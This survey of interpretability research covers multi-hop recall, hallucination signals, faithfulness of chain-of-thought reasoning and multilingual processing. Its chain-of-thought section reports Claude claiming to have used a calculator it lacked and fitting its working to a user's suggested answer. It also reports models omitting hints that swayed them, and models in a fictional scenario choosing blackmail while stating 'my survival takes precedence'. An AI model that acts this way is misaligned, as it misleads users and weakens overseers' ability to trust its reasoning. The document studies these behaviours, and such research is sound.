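In the last case, the researchers taught the model that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The answer can't have been in the training data, because the person didn't exist. The model knew only about 65 per cent of the real facts it needed, so its score of 20 per cent is better than it looks. This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary model can combine two facts it learned separately.

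Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the failures came from facts stored in the wrong order. They trained the facts needed first into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and those needed second into higher layers, but the model still failed. They point out that if order were the only problem, about half the facts should have been in the right order by chance.

Some researchers suspected that a name the model has just looked up is in a form suitable for output but not for looking up another fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found support for a similar idea in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented facts, some of which also appeared in two-step questions. The network learned to answer new two-step questions, but only if the fact needed for the second step had already been used for the second step of another question. If it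 had seen that fact only on its own, it failed, even though its lower layers correctly identified the answer to the first step.

When the network learns a fact in isolation, its lower layers can find the answer and its upper layers only have to pass it to the output. A two-step question requires the upper layers to look up a fact that only the lower layers have learned. Zhang and colleagues solved this problem by making the upper and lower halves of the network share weights, so the activity passed through the same layers twice. The new network could answer every kind of two-step question in their test.

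This may also explain why models could answer the Scala questions, a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. Ordinary text often refers to well-known things indirectly, so a model has probably had practice at looking up facts about Scala without seeing its name. The same is true of Texas and its capital, which makes the Dallas question easy.

### Problems with more than two steps

The Dallas trace covers one forward pass and two familiar facts. Lindsey and colleagues chose it from the prompts they could explain, and they report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On a long problem, a model may also write out its reasoning, so that it can read intermediate results from its own text and doesn't need to hold them all internally.

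Models may not follow the same order on longer chains of facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared around layer 4, on average before the first bridge entity. They did not see this on two-step questions. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. Patchscopes can be unreliable in early layers, and the model may not use an answer that is readable there. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that every chain works like a longer version of the Dallas path.

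The same study found that combining facts gets harder with each added step. Among questions for which GPT-J knew every individual fact, it correctly answered 44 per cent of those with two steps, 27 per cent with three and 19 per cent with four. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on multi-step questions. Each extra step required more layers, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps.

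Newer models can solve much harder problems without writing anything down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic used the Jacobian lens to read Claude's internal activity on a multi-step maths problem, and the intermediate steps appeared in the right order. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models on more than 30,000 questions without letting them write out their reasoning. They estimated that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about three minutes, and that the length of task models could complete at those odds had doubled roughly every year.

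Early indications were that the figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, was closer to 30 minutes. To answer one question, a model had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 of 20. Astra's accuracy fell to 70 per cent when the question identified Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, and to 20 per cent when it also identified the Danube only as the longest river flowing through Einstein's birthplace.

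Astra is very unlikely to have memorised the answer to a question this contrived, and the drop with each added description suggests that it has to work through at least some of the steps. It might still skip others, as Claude partly does with Texas. A model could also switch methods within a long problem, combining two facts correctly in one place and, a few lines later, wrongly subtracting five small kiwis because most word problems use every number.

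## Whether models know what they do not know

Chatbots often answer questions even when they lack the relevant facts. Researchers call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination. A popular explanation for hallucinations is that models cannot detect whether they have the facts, so they produce true and invented answers in the same way.

### Karpathy's "dream machines"

Andrej Karpathy gave a well-known version of this explanation on X in December 2023, when he wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do". In the post, reproduced in full in the forum thread *Rudy Rucker and John Walker on Artificial Intelligence in the Roaring Twenties*, he describes language models as "dream machines" that continue a prompt from a hazy memory of their training documents. According to Karpathy, the result is usually useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it is false.

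Karpathy then distinguished the language model from the assistant built around it, such as ChatGPT. He thought the assistant did have a hallucination problem, and he listed decoding uncertainty from the model's activations as one remedy. That could work only if the activations carried some sign of uncertainty, so his view was milder than the popular claim.

If the strong form of the popular claim is right, a model's internal activity just before it answers should look much the same whether it has learned the fact or is about to invent one, and the model should have no internal signal it could use to tell the two cases apart.

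This is close to the truth for a model that only continues text. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with pickleball and a description of the game. Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the study, told O'Reilly that the researchers had made the name up. A sport is still the best prediction because one nearly always follows these words.

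Developers train chatbots not to guess like this. When the researchers asked the same question in the chat format, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Claude does answer the question about Michael Jordan, so something in the model must distinguish the two names.

### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for that difference in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

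They then used sparse autoencoders to split the activity at the last token of each name into features, and gave each feature $j$ a score,

$$s_j = f_j^{\mathrm{known}} - f_j^{\mathrm{unknown}},$$

where each $f_j$ is the share of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. To find general features, they ranked each one by its worst score across the four categories. The best feature for unknown names, which they found by reversing the subtraction, was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

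The researchers tested whether these features affect refusals by asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. When they altered the weights so the model could no longer write to that feature's direction, it refused much less often. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the model's own activation vectors at the layers where they were added.

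The features also affect how a model looks up facts. Some attention heads in Gemma fetch information from a name, and they attend to the name more strongly when it is known. Boosting the unknown-name feature weakened this attention, even when the name was known. So these models seem to produce remembered and invented facts in somewhat different ways.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had no chat training. That model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and chat training seems to have made its refusals depend on this distinction.

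### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a similar distinction leads to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an attribution graph for the first word of Claude's apology about Batkin. Sports features promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features had more influence and produced the apology.

Features that are active in almost any chat prompt directly promote the "can't answer" group. This suggests that Claude refuses by default and can answer only when something switches the refusal off. Features for unfamiliar names add to the refusal. They also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because a general feature for first names feeds into them.

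For the question about Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features for Michael Jordan activated others that the researchers labelled "known entity" and "known answer", and these suppressed the refusal. The researchers then changed each group in the original model, and did the same for two questions about research papers:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
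| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes answers with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually refuses |

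Most of these results fit the graph, but the third does not. If the unfamiliar-name features promote refusal, activating them should have pushed Claude towards refusing the Jordan question. Claude's familiarity with Jordan may have been too strong to overcome, or the features may matter less than the graph suggests. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. There is good evidence that these features can control a refusal, but it is less clear how much of an ordinary refusal they explain.

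### A paper that Karpathy did not write

The two questions about papers show how this mechanism can go wrong. When Claude was asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who worked on the study, it said it could not confidently name one. The "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were all inactive.

When asked for a paper by Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the features that lead to a refusal. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, Claude refused.

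Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude hallucinated because it recognised Karpathy's name and so switched off its default refusal, even though it didn't know the answer. Once it had started to answer, a well-known deep learning paper was a sensible guess. Claude had a signal that separated Karpathy from Batson, but it reflected familiarity with the person rather than knowledge of the person's papers.

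### Recognising a name and knowing the answer

The evidence that models recognize names is much stronger than the evidence that they know whether they have a particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues classified names, rather than questions, as known or unknown, so a film could count as known even if the model was wrong about its running time. In Claude, the "known answer" features were active for a question that it got wrong, so "known answer" is too strong a label.

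In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this difference on a larger scale. They asked Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model to complete 12,293 factual statements, and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. The first kind relies on a real association, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training data often mentions the two together. The second kind has no such association behind it, as when a model gives a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

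To sort the errors, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association. They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the Llama probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 for errors without an association, but 0.58 to 0.69 for errors driven by one.

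Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. Llama learned to refuse 82 per cent of new questions of the first kind. When the researchers trained it on association-driven errors instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind.

Some of this similarity is unsurprising because the sorting method selects errors that depend on the name about as much as correct answers do. A model could have relied on the name and still had a separate signal that the answer was wrong, but the probes found little sign of one.

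The popular claim is nearly right for errors like Obama's birthplace, which made up 16 per cent of Llama's wrong answers overall and nearly 30 per cent for the most popular subjects. These errors are a minority, but people ask about popular subjects more often, and refusing questions about unfamiliar subjects would not prevent them.

There are some signs of a more specific kind of uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Among questions the model tried to answer, the feature's activity just before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73 on the same scale. The signal is useful but far from reliable, and it may still partly reflect how familiar the names were.

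Familiarity can't be the whole explanation for hallucinations either. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on invented entities, so every specific answer was a hallucination. Whether a model answered or refused depended strongly on the kind of fact requested. Models invented answers more often for relations where a single, simple linear formula works well for turning a subject's vector into the answer's vector. The study suggests that such a formula makes it easy to produce an answer for any subject, including one that doesn't exist.

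### How training rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models guess because both stages of training encourage it.

In the first stage, a model learns to match the text it reads. Spelling follows patterns, so it can learn to spell words correctly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has seen it only once has little to go on. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like this, a model whose probabilities fit its training data well will make errors at a rate of at least roughly

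$$\frac{\text{number of facts seen exactly once}}{\text{number of training examples}}.$$

If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, such a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the data is true.

The later stages could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage that. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of success is worth making. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering then beats abstaining only if

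$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. For a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake would cost nine points.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows that two models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they guess, and therefore in how often they are wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 52 per cent.

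On this account, a model can have information about its own uncertainty and still learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that activations carry signals of uncertainty. They also reproduce a result for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave its answers closely matched how often they were right. The match was worse afterward.

Incentives to guess can explain why a model might need only weak familiarity before it answers. The familiarity features in Claude's circuit explain why it guessed a paper for Karpathy but declined to guess one for Batson. Incentives don't explain that difference, since a test that rewards guessing would reward it in both cases.

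### Signals of uncertainty in newer models

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. They used questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing. Just before the first word of the reply, they compared the highest score for any token that could begin an answer with the highest score for any token that could begin an admission of ignorance:

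$$\Delta = \max_{\text{answer}} z - \max_{\text{abstain}} z.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model favours answering, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. In every model, $\Delta$ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about whether a question could be answered. But on average, $\Delta$ was still positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

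The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5 per cent of each model's attention heads and MLPs. The parts that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. In Claude, refusal seemed to be the default, although Lindsey and colleagues asked about unfamiliar people and used a different method.

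The two labels are too simple, because removing the parts that supposedly favour answering made models more likely to answer questions they had declined, the opposite of what the label suggests. The evidence that models make poor use of their own information is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of these parts, and its decisions about whether to answer were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. These results apply to unanswerable questions, however, and the study did not cover wrong answers to answerable ones.

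A successful probe may also be detecting features of the question instead of the model's knowledge. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its wording and topic. A probe on the model's activity before its first word predicted whether it would refuse or invent an answer. The probe outperformed the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference on the same questions was too small to be reliable.

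Qwen's refusals were a poor guide to what it knew. All 147 were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. It never refused the obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, and it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

Kazei also steered Qwen towards refusing. Its replies then began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. Forcing the opening words had the same effect. Steering the other way turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins, not what the model knows.

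Llama had a much stronger signal of whether its answer would be correct. On two standard trivia question sets, a probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 percentage points, and most of what it learned on one set of questions carried over to others. Kazei points out that Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe nothing similar. This extra training is a plausible explanation for Llama's stronger signal, but not a proven one, because the models differ in many other ways.

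## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Researchers would have less need for probes and attribution graphs if models wrote down how they reached their answers. Many chatbots appear to do this by writing a chain of thought before they answer, a series of steps that reads like someone working through the problem. Developers train some chatbots, known as reasoning models, to write long ones.

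Some people treat a model's written reasoning as a record of its thinking. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope behind this view, which is that watching a model think will let us catch flawed logic and bad intentions. Others treat the written reasoning as decoration that the model adds to an answer it has already chosen.

Each view has a good argument for it. Written steps can help a model reach answers that it couldn't reach in one forward pass, as they did for the models that Balesni and colleagues tested. By contrast, Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 only after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. But a model may have computed the answer to an easy question before it writes any steps, and it has learned from human text what a convincing explanation looks like.

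The two readings predict different results when someone changes a step or adds a hint:

| Change | If the text is a record | If the text is decoration |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a written step | The answer changes to match | The answer stays the same |
| A hint in the prompt changes the answer | The reasoning mentions the hint | The reasoning justifies the new answer in some other way |

A chain of thought can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A written step may well affect the answer even when the text leaves out something else that affected it.

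### Hints that models use and don't mention

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They put misleading cues into prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

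These rates vary widely between models. Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models and found rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

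The figures also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates differed even more between the reasoning and the final answer. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement of the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

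This evidence rules out the view that a chain of thought is a complete record, but it doesn't show that the text is decoration. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short explanation has to leave things out. They tested whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can still pass on its influence. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer after prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning it led to. The hint then has two effects:

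$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

The indirect effect comes only from the written reasoning, because the hint is no longer in the prompt. It should be zero if the reasoning has no influence on the answer. For a hint that a Stanford professor favoured some answer, the effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. However, the model used to detect mentions of the hint missed more than two-thirds of them, so some of the reasoning classified as silent about the hint may have mentioned the professor.

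Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Thought Branches* by choosing 40 silent examples by hand. They took reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had written after a professor's hint, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Hinted reasoning also contained the word "Wait" 30 per cent less often, which suggests the model reconsidered less often.

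Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The written reasoning influenced the answer, contrary to the view that such text is only decoration, but someone reading it as a record of how the answer was reached would have missed what had biased it.

### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

These tests change the text and check whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues instead used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular steps in its reasoning, and compared three cases.

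In one example, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 as a step in a larger problem. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which led to the value it wrote down. The written step accurately described that part of the computation.

In another example, Claude needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that Claude was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of saying something without regard for whether it is true.

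The remaining case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it could reach the user's answer only if the cosine was

$$4 \div 5 = 0.8.$$

In the graph, features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the coming multiplication by 5 combined to promote 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Claude presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. Claude was working backwards from a target, as it did when it planned a rhyme, but here the user had supplied the target. A reader would have had trouble noticing, because 0.8 looks like a reasonable approximation of the cosine of 23423 radians, which is about 0.755.

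When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for 4, 5 or division by 5, Claude's response moved away from 0.8. Suppressing the features for the result of the division made Claude less likely to write a number beginning with 8.

They then varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user had given. In the square-root problem, Claude always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right result regardless of the suggestion, despite some second-guessing. This is good support for the graphs, which had predicted which of the two calculations would follow the user's suggestion. The comparison also suggests that written reasoning is less trustworthy when it includes a step the model can't compute, since that is where Claude worked backwards.

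The researchers caution that their prompts were artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find, so the study doesn't show that the method would catch misleading reasoning that nobody suspected. The graphs are also incomplete. In the calculator case, Claude may have used knowledge that the graphs didn't capture, for example that the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1. The graphs also don't show why Claude attended to the user's suggestion.

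Tracing cases by hand is slow, and Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for internal signs of misleading reasoning that a program could detect. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) takes up this idea by building small graphs for selected sentences of the reasoning.

### How early a model settles on its answer

If the written reasoning is decoration, the model has already chosen its answer before the reasoning begins, and a probe should be able to detect that answer then. Researchers can test this on many more examples.

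In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes at the last token before the reasoning to predict how five small chat models would finally answer yes-or-no questions. Most probes scored above 0.9, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores were lower on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also tended to help most on that task. For example, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65 to 90 per cent.

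Steering along the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and the models made up reasons for the new one. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This resembles Claude's invented cosine, but it is weaker evidence that the answer was determined before the reasoning began. The researchers steered at every token the models wrote, including the reasoning and the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of what was computed beforehand.

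Two simpler tests from the same study show why "decoration" is too strong a word. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in at most 20 per cent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with mistaken reasoning, more than half of the answers about historical anachronisms changed in every model, even though the models didn't need the reasoning to answer these questions.

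Reasoning models can also lean towards a choice early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes on models' internal activations to predict whether they would call an outside tool. In some cases, the probes could detect the decision before the first token of reasoning. Steering the activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

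Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the models' reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and with a separate language model that saw only the text so far.

On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the immediate answer were accurate almost from the beginning, while the text didn't reveal the answer until later. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. Before it wrote any of this, the probe already predicted the answer with more than 90 per cent confidence.

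On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch between how quickly the probe and the text-only predictions improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's written reasoning on hard questions may still have lagged behind what it had worked out.

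The answer a probe detects can still change as the reasoning continues. In a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2, then switched when DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got to the fact that the question was about Python 3. But early answers on MMLU were seldom wrong. Stopping as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident preserved 97 per cent of the model's performance and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. Most of the text after that point was therefore unnecessary for the answer, even if it looked like deliberation.

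Expressions of doubt were more informative. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation were about twice as common in responses where the probe wasn't highly confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between the moment of doubt and a change in the probe's prediction, so these phrases are better evidence about a whole response than about the step where they appear.

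### Which written steps affect the answer

An early way to test individual reasoning steps was to introduce a mistake and see whether the answer changed. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), Lanham and colleagues used tests of this kind in 2023 and found that models depended more on their written reasoning as their size increased to 13 billion parameters, and less beyond that. Larger models can answer more questions without written reasoning, so this may reflect how easy the questions were for each model.

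Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that difficulty had a similar effect within a single model. They altered one step in reasoning that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. When they changed a number, the error reached the answer 3.9 per cent of the time in school-level maths problems and 64.5 per cent of the time in harder multistep arithmetic. Fewer errors reached the answer in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

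If an error inserted into the written reasoning carries through to the answer, the model has used the altered text. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the altered step or read it and noticed the mistake. Jia and Mu asked a language model to tell these cases apart, but small changes to that model's instructions moved the share of steps labelled as ignored from 4 to 89 per cent. Their results are good evidence that written reasoning matters more on hard tasks, but weak evidence that models ignore it on easy ones.

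Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored every step in the reasoning of newer models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked for the answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. Because other steps might contain the same information, they repeated this with all the earlier steps altered as well. The score is the average size of the two changes:

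$$\mathrm{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{earlier steps intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{earlier steps altered}}|\right).$$

On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The figure was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call these low-scoring steps decorative. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

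Asking a model for an immediate answer can miss steps that matter because they affect what it writes next. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a shortcut that suggests 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits.

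In the thirteenth sentence of its reasoning, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. It got 419,430, found that this takes 19 binary digits, and later explained why 20 was wrong. The thirteenth sentence contains no result, so a model made to answer right after it would still get the problem wrong. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish its reasoning 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it. The decision to convert greatly increased the model's chance of reaching 19.

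Across 20 responses to difficult maths problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer most. Sentences that carried out calculations had less effect, often because the plan had already determined them. This is a small study of one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, but it suggests that some steps Zhao and colleagues call decorative may guide the rest of the reasoning.

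A model's written plan can affect what it does even when its stated reason for the plan does not. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. The reasoning sometimes included statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers resampled the reasoning until such statements no longer appeared, and this made almost no difference to whether the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone who read the reasoning as a record of how the model decided would have learned what it was about to do but probably misunderstood why.

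All these experiments change the text and infer what the model used. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, changed the model's internal activity instead. In their experiment, Qwen3-4B followed chains of invented facts, writing down the name it reached at each step. They then replaced the activity at one of those names with activity from a run that had reached a different name. In 76.9 per cent of cases, the final answer changed to the one the new name implied. Replacing the activity at random positions did this about 11 per cent of the time.

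This is strong evidence that the model looked up the next fact using the name it had written. Editing the name in the text worked more often, in 88.2 per cent of cases, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their steps. Patching may instead understate it. Even patching the original fact in the prompt changed only 83 per cent of the answers, so patching seems to miss some of the influence.

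The smaller model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, is an exception to the pattern that written steps matter more on harder problems. Its steps determined the answer in 68 per cent of cases when it had to combine two facts, but in only 30 per cent when it had to combine six. A hard problem may force a capable model to rely on its written steps, but a weaker model may fail to use them.

### When each reading holds

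The view that written reasoning is just decoration is most accurate for easy questions, especially ones that mainly require recall. DeepSeek-R1 often reached its answers to these before the text revealed them, and it could have stopped writing much earlier. The text can still affect the answer even when a model doesn't need it. Cox and colleagues tested small models that could answer without their reasoning, and a faulty version of that reasoning still misled them.

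Written reasoning is most accurate as a record of how the answer was reached when a capable model needs several steps that it can't complete in one forward pass. The written steps then contain results or plans that the answer depends on, as in the base-16 problem. Even then, the text doesn't fully explain why the model wrote it. For example, a professor's hint can influence all of the reasoning without being mentioned.

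The invented cosine shows that written reasoning can look correct without showing how the answer was reached. A reader could check that 0.8 times 5 is 4 and find no error, although Claude had chosen 0.8 so that the product would be 4. A correct answer doesn't show that the model reached it by the written reasoning, either. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how well the earlier steps a model relied on matched the ones its written argument needed. They found only a weak or inconsistent link between this match and whether the answer was right.

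## Whether models think in English

Many people believe that when a chatbot is asked a question in another language, it translates the question into English, thinks about it, and translates the answer back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 news article's claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian".

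Users have good reasons to suspect that models think in English. According to annettevee, in *ai and small languages*, chatbots' writing in other languages often sounds translated, with slightly odd grammar and American manners. Israeli researchers laughed when ChatGPT ended a professional letter with the Hebrew equivalent of "Have a nice day!" *I play of the cello* (2026) cites more systematic studies, in which models overused English-like vocabulary and preferred English word order in languages where word order is free.

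But a model's Hebrew could sound translated from English even if the model doesn't use English internally. Developers often build multilingual datasets by translating English ones, as *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) points out. A model that learned some of its Hebrew from these translations would sound like them.

The strongest form of the claim is that the model internally translates the user's words into English and works out its answer in English. If so, English words should be readable from the middle layers, and a model that had never seen English would have to use some other language. The main alternatives are that models use concepts common to all languages, or that they work separately in each language.

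### English words in the middle layers

Wendler and colleagues tested Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", the French for "flower". At the end of the prompt, they applied the logit lens, which converts activity in the middle layers into a prediction of the next word.

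In the 80-layer version of the model, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent was noticeable in the first 40 layers. The English word then dominated until layer 70, and the Chinese word only in the last ten layers. English also came first when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese text, which involves no translation.

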